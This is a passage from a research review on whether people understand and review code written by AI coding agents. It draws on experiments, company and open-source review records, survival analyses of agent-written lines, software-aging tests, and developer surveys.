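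The tools also made delegation easier in some experiments than in others. Balepur and colleagues' agent edited files directly, and some students accepted its changes without looking at them. Oertel and colleagues used a smaller model on their own computers, with its reasoning mode switched off. When the researchers gave it only the description of the grade task, its first attempt failed in all ten trials. Participants therefore had to add context or fix the code, and probably learned something about the code by doing so.

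People who delegated could still learn a lot if they stayed engaged. Two of Shen and Tamkin's participants had the assistant generate the code, then asked it questions until they understood the result. They averaged 86%, the highest score of any group. Four others also used the assistant heavily, but repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code. They averaged 24% and were the slowest.

Other experiments found similar patterns. Among Balepur and colleagues' agent users, those who accepted changes one file at a time scored 78%, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically. In Qiao and colleagues' experiment, the half of the students with higher quiz scores went back to look at the code an average of 10.8 times after writing it, while the other half did so 2.3 times. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, participants took longest to find errors if they had both kept most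 of the model's code and pasted much of the task description into their prompts.

These results don't prove that more careful habits cause better understanding, because the participants chose how to use AI, and stronger programmers may work more carefully. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the students who reviewed each file had also scored higher on a web programming test beforehand. Even so, they averaged lower than the chatbot users, who had written their own code. To separate habits from ability, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different ways of using the same tool.

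The size and novelty of the task matter too. Oertel and colleagues' participants could read a whole program in two or three minutes, and some expected the gap to be bigger for larger programs. Qiao and colleagues used a larger application, but the students had written almost none of it, with or without Copilot. Many of the questions were about the existing code, so writing the new feature by hand may not have helped students much in answering them. The gap might be bigger for a large program that one person built mostly with an agent, but none of these experiments tested that.

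The choice of measure probably matters most. Students who knew more about web programming built better pages with the chatbot. With the agent, beginners' pages were as accurate as those of stronger students, but the beginners understood their own pages less well. Qiao and colleagues likewise found that the students who passed the most additional tests with Copilot did not gain more in understanding.

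A manager can therefore no longer learn much about what an employee understands from whether the program works. The logistics manager's dashboard loaded the right tables and drew clear charts, which would once have suggested that its maker knew how it counted late orders.

### Small programs, older models and single users

All these experiments used AI well behind what companies use now. Shen and Tamkin's assistant ran on GPT-4o, and Balepur and colleagues' agent ran on GPT-4.1. Borg and colleagues collected their data between October 2024 and January 2025, and saw no participant hand the whole task to an autonomous agent. Current agents can often finish a day's worth of programming without supervision.

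Better models could make people understand the code less, because people learn partly by dealing with a model's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because people have fewer questions to think through. Oertel and colleagues point out that better models could also improve understanding if they write code that is closer to what people expect. These experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

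The researchers also removed or restricted AI when they tested people. At work, an employee could ask an agent to find the reversed condition or explain an extract, and a current agent would often get it right. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how hard AI-written code is to repair in practice. But unaided understanding matters for oversight, because a person who can only repeat an agent's explanation has no independent way to notice when it is wrong.

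Most participants took their test soon after finishing the code, so these experiments don't show how the gap in understanding between people who wrote code by hand and people who used AI changes over weeks. It might shrink as people forget the details of what they wrote by hand, since memory accounted for much of their advantage in finding errors. Or it might grow, if people remember the reasons for their own design choices longer than they remember the code. The answer matters to a company that needs to explain a figure from last quarter.

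The experiments also tested people individually, whereas Storey's account of cognitive debt concerns teams. If one developer can't explain a program but a colleague can, the company still has somebody to ask. None of the experiments had a colleague review the code, so they can't show how much of the lost knowledge an ordinary review would restore. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies can measure how people build skills, but not across all the places where people use AI. Usage data cover far more people but don't show what they learned.

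The planted errors differ from the dashboard's problem in a more basic way. Oertel and colleagues gave participants a description of what each program should do, and every error made the program contradict it. In the dashboard's case, either delivery date fits the manager's request, so someone could understand every line of the query and still not realise that the agent had chosen between them. The share of planted errors that people find therefore doesn't measure how often they would notice a decision that an agent made for them.

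Participants in these experiments produced each program only once, but an employee might regenerate a disposable tool ten times in a few months. Each version contains code that nobody has seen. What the employee learned from earlier versions might help, because the tool's purpose stays the same, or it might mislead them if, for example, the new version counts late orders differently. Researchers could test this by having some people use ten requests to edit one program while others regenerate it each time, then asking everyone where a particular number came from.

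## Review records from a company and from open-source AI projects

In ordinary work, unlike in the experiments, a colleague may review the code. Code-hosting services record who opened each pull request, who approved it, what they wrote about it and when it merged. Researchers can therefore count hundreds of thousands of reviews, although the records don't show what any reviewer understood.

### A company that set out to double its output

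*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month within a year. The company did not limit their spending on AI tools. It gave the researchers its tool logs and the history of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, about 90% of new pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work.

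The researchers compared each developer's output with the same person's output in earlier months, because developers who took up AI early had already been producing far more than their colleagues. Comparing users with non-users would have credited AI with that existing difference. Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could use colleagues whose AI use didn't change in a given month to account for other changes at the company. If a developer's output rose 30% after starting with AI while those colleagues' output rose 10%, the researchers would credit AI only with the growth beyond 10%.

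Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design. It assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without AI. Developers' output was flat in the months before they started using AI, which supports the assumption. But the method can't rule out that some people decided to work differently in the same month they took up AI.

Output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. By April 2026, the main estimate of the gain was about 1.5 times. The raw figures rose from 21 to 44 pull requests per active developer per month, partly because of changes that affected everyone. The size of AI's effect is uncertain. The basic method gives an average gain of 42% over all the months after a developer started, while two stricter methods give 14% and 18%, and chance could explain both of these smaller gains.

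The staggered comparison measures what developers produced. The whole company shared one review process, so the researchers could describe how review changed as AI use spread but couldn't estimate how much it would have changed without AI.

### How the load on each reviewer doubled

Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests at the company grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of 1.5, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which gave reviewers more to read.

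Over the study period, the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. He and colleagues call a review substantive if a person wrote at least one comment, and an approval silent if it has no comment. The share with a substantive review fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with only a silent approval stayed around half. The table applies these shares to the hypothetical starting point of 1,000 pull requests.

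| Pull requests per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive human review | 390 | 650 |
| Silent approval only | 500 | 1,460 |
| No human review | 110 | 990 |
| Total | 1,000 | 3,100 |

In this example, reviewers comment on two-thirds more pull requests than before, but there are now 150 reviewers instead of 100, so each still comments on only about four a month. Silent approvals per reviewer double from 5 to about 10. The company's own figures for the median reviewer follow the same pattern. Commented reviews stayed at about three a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers were already commenting on about as many pull requests as they could and approved the rest without comment.

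The number of pull requests that no colleague reviewed grew about ninefold in the example, much faster than one would guess from the percentages. The person who submitted such a change may still have read and understood it. But if an agent wrote the code and that person only checked that it worked, nobody has read it.

A reviewer who approves without commenting may have read every line and found nothing to say, or may have just clicked a button to clear the queue. The rate at which a colleague read the code carefully is therefore probably between the 21% with written comments and the 68% with any review.

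The share of pull requests that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, passing the share that humans reviewed within months of the mandate. Late in the study, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. This automated review does not spread knowledge of the code among employees.

This arrangement kept work moving but did not speed up careful human review. Before output rose sharply, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with substantive review took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The same figure for all merged pull requests came back down because fewer of them waited for substantive review.

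### Reverts and follow-up fixes

He and colleagues found no sign that developers had to undo or repair a larger share of changes, as they should have if thinner review had let through many more faulty ones. The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly across the company and didn't rise for individual developers after they started using AI. Each developer made 1.4 times as many reverts, but 1.8 times as many pull requests overall.

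The researchers also checked how often authors opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week of merging a change. They did so about five percentage points more often after AI-labelled changes, but they also opened new features about five points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general. The 0.3-point difference between the two increases could easily be chance (p = 0.78).

The company tripled its output and merged much of it without human review, yet the share of work it had to undo did not rise. This is good evidence that quality doesn't collapse when colleagues review less code. He et al. conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they don't rule out smaller harms.

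The researchers' measure of fixes is coarse, which is one reason for caution. Developers opened a bug fix within a week after 45.5% of their own pull requests, and many of those fixes probably had nothing to do with the earlier change. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of about plus or minus two percentage points, so the measure could miss a small rise. It also excludes repairs by other people. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than the total, and the researchers had no records showing whether these fixed old defects or new ones.

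A more precise method did find a difference in open-source projects. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed merged pull requests from five coding agents and looked for fixes by anyone that touched the same files within 30 days. They then used a language model, which they checked against human judgements, to decide whether each fix repaired the earlier change.

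Over the same period, 3.7% of agents' changes and 2.3% of people's changes needed a verified fix. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The company study could have missed a gap as small as this one of 1.3 percentage points. These agents date from the first half of 2025, so the gap may be different now.

Revert rates vary as much between agents as between agents and people. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) reports that developers reverted 6.1% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% of those from people and 14.5% of those from another agent, Devin. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) counted commits, which are individual saved changes to a project. In projects with commits from Claude Code, developers reverted 1.1% of the agent's commits and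 1.6% of human commits. In projects with commits from the agent OpenHands, they reverted 1.4% of the agent's commits and 1.0% of human commits.

Khosravani and Mockus also found that when a person fixed a bug, the previous commit to the same file came from an agent less often than agents' share of commits would predict. This measure leaves out fixes made by agents, which may explain why the result seems to contradict the higher rate of fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found. In their study, 70% of the fixes to agents' pull requests came from the same agent. When an agent introduces a defect and later repairs it, there may be no person who understands either change.

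Reverts and fixes also depend on someone noticing a problem. Suppose a company merges 100 faulty changes, and people notice and revert 30 of them. If it later merges 200 faulty changes but people notice only 15% of them, because fewer people read the code, there are still 30 reverts. The logistics manager's dashboard would never appear in such a count, because its figure of 5% late orders looks plausible and nobody has a reason to undo anything.

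Serious incidents may be too rare to affect these rates, even though one change that leaks customer records can do more harm than hundreds of ordinary reverted changes. He and colleagues had no incident records. Staff may also end an outage by switching off a feature or restoring a backup, without opening a pull request that counts as a revert or a fix.

Lost understanding is harder still to detect this way. A change that works leaves the same record whether or not anyone can explain it. As Naur observed, the loss may show only when someone asks for a modification. That could be years later, but the study ended ten months after the mandate. If the software is disposable, the owner may respond to a problem by regenerating the whole program, which leaves neither a revert nor a bug fix.

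### Review in open-source AI projects

A single company with generous AI budgets and a public target may be unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing whether developers can explain their work, and supports the idea with public review records from 2,135 repositories at 224 organisations that develop AI. It compares records from January to March 2024, before today's coding agents, with records from October 2025 to June 2026.

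The researchers identified AI use from traces such as commit signatures, agents' accounts and branch names generated by AI tools. By the last quarter, 17% of pull requests had such traces. The true share is higher because many tools leave no traces, so the group without detected AI use includes some AI-written code.

A pull request counted as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it, with or without comments, within eight weeks. The comment rate covers only reviewed pull requests and counts comments attached to specific lines of code.

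| Pull requests | Reviewed, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| AI use detected | – | 71% | – | 1.4 |
| Very high-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Bodkin and colleagues call the very high-volume accounts "fleet operators" because such accounts use automation to submit large numbers of pull requests. But they included every account that merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter they studied, and didn't check whether agents wrote the code. These accounts already received less review in early 2024, so bulk submissions got light review before coding agents were common. The 42 accounts then grew from 4.7% to 15.2% of merged pull requests, while people reviewed even less of their work.

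Across all three groups combined, people reviewed 76% of merged pull requests in early 2024 and 68% in June 2026. Without the few dozen high-volume accounts, the rate was 77% both times, so those accounts explain nearly all of the fall.

The fall also depends on which projects are included. In the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter studied, the overall review rate rose slightly, from 76% to 78%. The decline came from projects that were new or less consistently active. By contrast, review at the company that He and colleagues studied declined within an existing organisation. The difference may be because maintainers of established open-source projects often receive code from strangers and firmly require someone to approve it, while a company can decide to trust its employees and an AI reviewer.

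Comments per 1,000 lines fell by more than half even where review rates held steady. That ratio depends on the length of pull requests as well as on reviewers' attention. Among pull requests without detected AI use, the average length of a reviewed pull request grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the average number of comments on it fell from about 1.5 to 1.1. The increase in length explains more of the drop than the decrease in comments does.

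In the same counts, AI-written code has a lower comment rate because its pull requests are longer. In June 2026, a reviewed pull request with detected AI use also received about 1.1 comments on average, but was about 770 lines long.

Bodkin and colleagues say the falling rate suggests reduced attention, which seems fair. A reviewer who makes one comment on 770 lines has probably examined each line less closely than one who makes one comment on 300. However, the line counts include generated files, which people may have no reason to read. AI reviewers may also catch small problems first, leaving people less to comment on.

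### Whether AI-written changes get less review

The two studies appear to disagree on whether AI-written changes are less likely to get a human review. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size. AI-labelled changes were just as likely as others to get a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. In the open-source records, people reviewed AI-written changes less often in most months, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points.

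Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies combine their data. Bodkin and colleagues count every pull request equally in their main figures, so the busiest repositories have the most influence. When they instead weighted repositories by number of regular contributors, the consistent gap disappeared. In June 2026, the weighted review rates were 78.1% with detected AI use and 78.2% without.

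An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose one project reviews 90% of its pull requests and another reviews 60%, and each reviews AI-written code at the same rate as other code. Each merges 1,000 pull requests. AI wrote 100 of them in the first project and 500 in the second. Combined, people reviewed 390 of the 600 AI-written pull requests (65%) and 1,110 of the 1,400 others (79%). The AI-written pull requests have a lower combined rate only because most of them come from the project that reviews less of all its code.

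A third study, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), supports this explanation. It found that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests had no recorded review. But in repositories that also contained human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's. These rates are far below Bodkin and colleagues' because Duma and colleagues treated pull requests without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had approved them.

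Reviewers therefore don't seem to give a change less attention just because an agent wrote it. Teams that produce a lot of code with AI may instead review less of their code, whether or not AI wrote it. If so, labelling AI-written changes wouldn't be enough to find the ones that nobody has read. The company's evidence on this is limited because, by the end, few pull requests without the AI label were left for comparison.

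People can take part in reviews of agents' changes as often as in reviews of other people's changes, but do different things in them. Duma and colleagues sorted human comments by purpose and found that about 26% of those on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% of those on people's changes. Someone can give that instruction after reading only an error message. Among reviewed pull requests, 8% of agents' were reviewed by people alone, compared with 25% of people's.

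This makes it harder to interpret any finding that AI-written code attracts more discussion. The study by He and colleagues doesn't report how many of the extra human comments at the company were instructions of this kind. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code. The reviewers may have examined the code more closely, or the agent may have needed more instructions. The study by He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds.

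### Code that never enters a pull request

Both main studies start from pull requests, so they leave out code that people commit directly to a project. Khosravani and Mockus found traces of Claude Code in the commits of 7,102 public repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. An existing collection of agents' pull requests included only 1,915 repositories that used Claude Code, and it missed 79% of the repositories found through commits.

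Their method also misses some agent activity. Codex usually leaves identifying traces in pull requests instead of commits, so counting commits missed almost all of the repositories where it was active. Some other tools leave only a settings file or no trace. Every method requires the code to be in a repository that researchers can search.

Many disposable programs never become part of a pull request. An employee may run a script once from a laptop or keep a small tool in a personal folder, and an agent may publish a dashboard directly. So the 32% of the company's pull requests that had no human review does not include these programs.

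The programs missing from the records are unlikely to resemble the ones in them. People who open pull requests have usually learned to program in teams, and their projects have at least some process for checking changes. A manager who builds a tool alone may have neither that experience nor such a process. The review rate for these tools is probably lower than any in these studies, but review records can't confirm this or show how many of the tools exist.

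A company could make a rough estimate by comparing the number of lines its coding agents write with the number that reach its shared repositories. The difference would include both drafts deleted within minutes and tools still running, so the company would also need to find out which programs were still in use. He and colleagues had logs of both AI use and pull requests, but used them to study output and review rather than to make this estimate.

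## How long AI-written code stays in use

Review records stop when a pull request merges, so they can't show how long unread code stays in a system. The earlier model of accumulating tools assumed two weeks. For shared code, researchers can check the Git history, which shows when each line was added and which later commit changed or deleted it.

### The disposable code hypothesis

The idea that AI-written code doesn't last comes largely from GitClear, a company that analyses code histories. According to *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), GitClear examined about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023. It found that churn, the share of lines that developers reverted or updated within two weeks of writing them, rose as AI coding assistants spread.

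This finding led Rahman and colleagues to propose the "disposable code hypothesis", that teams merge agents' code quickly and then change or delete it soon afterwards. "Disposable" here describes what happens to the code, whatever the team planned, since a team may rewrite code it meant to keep or go on using a script it meant to delete.

GitClear's figures can't confirm or refute the hypothesis. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that GitClear compared code from before and after GitHub Copilot arrived without identifying which code AI had written. Any other change in how people developed software over those years could also have raised churn. The 153 million lines also predate the release of the coding agents that later studies examined.

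### Survival analysis and the hazard ratio

A better test is to track individual lines written by agents and by people. But many lines will still be unchanged when the study ends, and nobody knows how much longer they will last. Leaving them out would make code seem shorter-lived than it is, because only lines that had already changed would count, while treating them as permanent would make it seem too durable.

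Survival analysis solves this by including each line for as long as researchers could observe it. The hazard on a given day after the merge is the share of still-unchanged lines that change that day. The hazard ratio is the hazard for agents' lines divided by the hazard for people's lines.

Suppose 2 in every 1,000 unchanged human-written lines change each day. After 150 days, about 26% will have changed. If the hazard ratio is 0.83, then 1.66 in every 1,000 unchanged agent-written lines change each day, and about 22% will have changed by then. If the ratio is 1.5, about 36% will have changed. The disposable code hypothesis predicts a ratio above 1, especially in the first weeks.

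### Testing the hypothesis on 215 projects

Rahman and colleagues followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source repositories. They tracked each line until a later commit changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025, which allowed at least five months of possible tracking for every line. Some projects rewrite their code much more often than others, so the researchers compared lines written by agents only with lines written by people in the same repository.

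Agents' lines changed somewhat later (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93). The table separates Devin, which its maker markets as an autonomous engineer, from four agents that usually work on tasks a developer starts and supervises.

| Who wrote the code | Changed within 14 days | Changed by the end of 2025 | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code | 8.3% | 24.1% | 0.76 |
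| Devin | 12.0% | 38.0% | 0.95 |
| People | 9.6% | 34.5% | – |

Devin's hazard ratio is slightly below 1 even though more of its lines changed, because the percentages combine all the repositories and the ratio compares code within each one.

These figures give every pull request equal weight. Rahman and colleagues explain why with an invented project in which one pull request adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, while 99 others add ten lines each that never change. The share of code that changed is 91% if every line counts equally, but 1% if every pull request does. When the researchers weighted their own data by line, the hazard ratio was 0.91, with a confidence interval (0.69 to 1.20) that included both longer and shorter lives for agents' code.

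The claim that agents' code lasts longer is therefore fragile, because it depends on the weighting and rests mainly on the results for Copilot and Codex. About a quarter of the difference reflects which files the agents worked on. When the researchers compared only code merged in the same month, the difference for the supervised agents nearly disappeared, although few projects had suitable pairs. But none of these checks shows that agents' code as a whole is soon rewritten. In the first two weeks, the period GitClear measured, the hazard ratio was 1.01.

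### How much the result depends on the method

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (November 2026), the same researchers, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, examined how far such results depend on the method. They analysed their data in 88 ways, 44 for the supervised agents and 44 for Devin, varying choices such as how to weight the code, which files to include and what counts as a change.

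| Compared with people's code | Changed later | No clear difference | Changed sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents | 24 | 19 | 1 |
| Devin | 1 | 40 | 3 |

The choice of method hardly affected the direction of the result for the supervised agents, but Devin's result varied widely with the method. A single pull request contained 41.7% of Devin's lines, and few of those lines changed, so Devin's code looked more durable when every line counted equally than when every pull request did.

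How the researchers calculated uncertainty mattered even more. One commit can change thousands of lines in a project, so those lines are not independent observations. Twenty-two of the analyses compared Devin's code with people's code across all repositories. Fifteen of them showed Devin's code changing sooner when the researchers treated every line as independent, but only three did once they allowed for lines in the same repository changing together.

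The lack of a clear difference for Devin is weak evidence that its code lasts as long as people's. Only 31 repositories contained code from both, so the comparison within repositories would have reliably detected a difference only if the hazard for Devin's code was at least about three times that for people's code, or at most about a third of it.

The researchers also compared ways of tracking a line of code. Some studies identify a line by its number in the file, but that number shifts whenever someone adds a line above it. In a hand-checked sample, only about 36% of the changes this method recorded were real, while a method that follows the line itself was right about 99% of the time. With the better method, and counting every line equally, later commits had changed 20.1% of the supervised agents' lines, 21.5% of Devin's and 25.0% of those written by people by the end of 2025.

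Projects differed far more than these averages suggest. In one project, later commits changed 17% of the supervised agents' lines and 93% of people's. In another, they changed 73% of the agents' lines and 1% of people's, although that project had only 30 agent-written lines to track. A company could therefore learn little from the average about how long its own code will last.

### Early rewrites and bug fixes

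A less reassuring study, *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026), found more churn in agents' code than in people's. The researchers collected about 112,000 pull requests from the summer of 2025 and checked the merged code after three days, one week and three weeks.

Part of the disagreement is about timing. Rahman and colleagues also found that agents' lines changed slightly sooner at first. After 30 days, about 88% to 89% of agents' lines were unchanged, compared with just over 90% of people's. The order reversed after six to nine weeks, so a study that stops at three weeks would miss the reversal. However, when Rahman and colleagues imitated Popescu and colleagues' method on their own data, the extra early churn appeared for only some agents, and it disappeared when they compared code within the same repository.

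Some early changes also finish the original work rather than discard it. Half of the commits in which Devin changed its own code came within about three days of the merge. In a sample of 20, 14 continued the original work or were the next in a series of similar changes.

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed lines of code in 182 open-source projects for up to 13 months to see when and why they changed. They found no clear difference in how soon agents' and people's lines changed overall (hazard ratio 1.11, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). But the rate of corrective changes was 49% higher for agents' lines than for people's. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

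This result also depends on the method, because researchers must infer from a commit whether it fixed a bug. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on their data, labels based mainly on keywords gave a hazard ratio of 0.68 for corrections to agents' code, and labels from language models gave 1.37. Neither differed clearly from 1. Xia and Miller had checked their own labels against 100 hand-labelled commits and found very good agreement, so their result deserves some weight. It also fits Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' finding that agents' changes more often need a fix.

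Even if the excess of bug fixes is real, it affects a small part of the code. By far the most common outcome for an agent-written line in these projects is to go unchanged for months.

### What this means for code that nobody read

These studies suggest that merged code is unlikely to be replaced soon, so expecting to replace it is a weak reason to approve it with little reading. In the re-analysis, about four in five agent-written lines were unchanged after at least five months, and the projects had set no date for removing them.

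Half of the merged Codex pull requests that Popescu and colleagues collected were merged within 30 seconds of opening. Developers may have read the code in Codex's own interface before opening the pull request, and many of these projects were small personal ones. But where nobody read the code first, the only planned review lasted 30 seconds at most, and the code may stay in use for months.

Xia and Miller also found that, across 177 projects, the hazard ratio for later changes to agents' code was about 6% higher for each extra 10 percentage points of pull requests merged without review. Reviewers may catch problems before the merge that other teams repair afterwards, and teams that skip review may also prefer to polish their code after merging. The link is weak, since the six project characteristics in the analysis together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

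### Unmodified, used and understood

None of this shows that the surviving code is good, or even that anyone runs it. Git's history looks the same whether a line stays unchanged because it works, because nobody has noticed its fault, because the program around it has been abandoned, or because developers are afraid to touch code they can't explain.

Whether code changes seems to depend heavily on how much work is going on around it. Rahman and colleagues tried to predict which files that agents had changed would change again. A simple model that used only a file's size and its recent changes ranked a file that later changed above one that didn't 78% of the time. A model that used the words in the code did so 70% of the time. Survival therefore partly measures whether people are still working on that part of a project, and is weak evidence of the code's quality.

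Test code also made up 36% of the supervised agents' lines, compared with 24% of people's, and it tends to stay unchanged for longer. This did not explain the difference in survival, but it shows that a line can last without doing anything for the program's users.

The measure can also understate how long a program stays in use, because people may keep using it while its lines change. By the end of 2025, later commits had modified 84% of the files that agents worked on, although most of the agents' lines in them were intact. In an extreme case, if the logistics manager has an agent rewrite the late-orders dashboard every month, few of its lines will survive, yet purchasing may rely on it for years. Similarly, rebuilding a file that a program generates automatically makes all its lines look modified, so Rahman and colleagues left such files out of their main analysis.

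It is even harder to infer whether people understand the code. In the re-analysis, people's accounts made 88% of the commits that first changed agents' lines. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that most fixes to agents' changes came from the same agent, but their finding covers a narrower kind of work, so both results can be true. A commit from a person's account doesn't prove that the person read the code, since an agent may have written the change on the person's computer.

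If nobody changes the code, people may never have a reason to read it. The dashboard's query could use the carrier's revised delivery date for a year. A survival study would count those lines among the most durable, but by then the manager would probably have forgotten whatever the agent had explained about them.

### Programs left running

A program can also deteriorate gradually during a long run, even if its code stays the same. Engineers call this "software aging", a different sense of the term from Parnas's. For example, a program may keep adding records to memory without removing them until the computer slows down or the program crashes. A tool built for one meeting may never run long enough for this to matter, unless it is left running.

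In *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems*, Santos, Andrade and Natella (2025) used Bolt, a tool that builds programs from written requests, to generate four small web applications. The applications joined images into an animation, stored credit card passwords, monitored a computer's processes and checked whether online services were available. After all four passed tests of their basic functions, the researchers sent them a constant stream of requests for 50 hours. Memory use rose in all four applications. Responses slowed in two and sped up in the other two.

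*Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, covered the same four tasks in three programming languages, using a different AI tool for each language. In 48-hour runs, memory use rose steadily in 11 of the 12 applications. Response times rose in eight, though in one a single spike explained most of the rise. The other seven slowed by no more than about 20 milliseconds over the whole run.

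The memory growth was also too slow to notice during a meeting. The fastest rate was about 4.4 megabytes an hour, or roughly 200 megabytes over the test. At that rate, it would add about 3 gigabytes a month, which could eventually exhaust a small server. But the rate may not stay constant, and most dashboards receive far fewer requests than these applications did.

The researchers measured memory use for the whole server, including the operating system, so a rise doesn't prove that the application was at fault. But when they inspected the code, they found plausible causes in several applications. Some stored records without a limit or deletion rule, and others could leave temporary files behind after an error. Ordinary functional tests can miss such faults because they finish in minutes.

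AI-written programs may be no worse than others in this respect. Santos and colleagues also ran three human-written Python programs that did similar jobs, and memory use rose faster in all three than in the AI-generated Python versions. The programs differed in too many ways for a fair comparison of human and AI code. It is more useful to compare monitored and unmonitored software. Someone who looks after a server will notice rising memory use and restart or repair the program. If the company has forgotten the tool exists, the first sign may be a failure in something else on the same machine.

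### Code outside these studies

The code histories come from a narrow part of what agents write. Rahman and colleagues started with 932,791 pull requests by agents and used 1,470, fewer than 2 in every 1,000, because a fair comparison required established projects with suitable merged code from both agents and people. Xia and Miller also excluded most of their candidate projects, keeping only those with sustained activity from both agents and people.

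Agents do much of their work elsewhere. GitHub users can star a repository to show interest or save it for later. In the sample of Popescu and colleagues, 75% of Codex's pull requests and 52% of Claude Code's went to repositories without any stars, compared with 41% of people's. Some of these repositories may be personal experiments, which makes them closer to disposable software than anything in the survival studies. If their owners abandon them, the code will remain unchanged indefinitely and would appear extremely durable in a survival analysis.

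The survival studies also track code only after it is merged, so they miss drafts that people discard before then. If an agent writes five versions of a script in an afternoon and a person keeps only one, the studies miss the other four, even though those fit the disposable code hypothesis.

None of these researchers followed a company's one-off tool from its creation to its last use, so their studies don't measure how long the whole program stays in use. The same method would work if a tool's "death" were defined as the last time anyone opened it or relied on its output, and tools still in use were counted up to the end of the study. A company could get the start date and some of the use from its hosting logs. It would have to ask people about the rest, because the logs wouldn't record that someone in purchasing is still copying the 5% figure from an old spreadsheet.

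## What developers and AI companies say about code they no longer read

Code histories record when a line changed but not whether anyone read it, so researchers have interviewed and surveyed developers and studied their blog and forum posts. AI companies have also published figures about their own staff. These accounts help explain why people stop reading code and what they do instead. They are weaker evidence of how common this is, since many come from people who chose to write about the problem or from companies that sell coding agents.

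### Reviewers who can't keep up

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) studied reviewers at a large software company. The paper doesn't name the company, but three of its four authors work at Microsoft and the fourth did the research as an intern there. The researchers interviewed 24 developers, most with heavy review loads, and emailed a survey to 28,130 people who had recently commented on code. Of these, 2,590 (9%) answered at least part of it in July and August 2026.

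The table shows how often reviewers encountered four problems and how that had changed since their colleagues began writing code with AI. Only people who had reviewed code before then could make the comparison, and most saw only some of the questions, so the last two columns are based on roughly 240 to 320 answers per row.

| Problem | At least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often than before AI |
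|---|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Keeping up with the volume of code had become harder for 56% of reviewers and easier for 22%. Most (71%) said they now focus on larger questions, such as what a change is for and how it fits the design. In the interviews, some developers welcomed this because AI now catches small mistakes. Others no longer had time to read every line.

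*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory that this shift may have a downside even when reviewers pay close attention. The researchers first tried counting reviews, but the direction of their results depended on whether they counted the developer who prompted an agent as a reviewer. So they studied what developers say instead. They collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads, narrowed them to recent discussions of code review, and had a language model label passages in a random sample of 3,100. They then worked out, largely by hand, how the claims fit together.

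In their theory, a reviewer who checks only the purpose and overall design of a change never builds a detailed picture of the code. One writer in the sample compared this to eating in a restaurant: "We are not reviewing the recipe. We are tasting the dish." The theory also describes a loop in which more code leaves less time for each change, so reviewers skim, learn less about the code, and find the next change harder to judge. Tidy AI-written code can make this worse, because reviewers relax when code looks professional.

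The review records are consistent with the first step of the loop, since approvals without comments doubled along with the load on each reviewer, while reviews with comments stayed flat. Nobody has tested the whole loop, which Agarwal and colleagues present as a set of hypotheses. They drew on people's opinions, some of which AI may have written.

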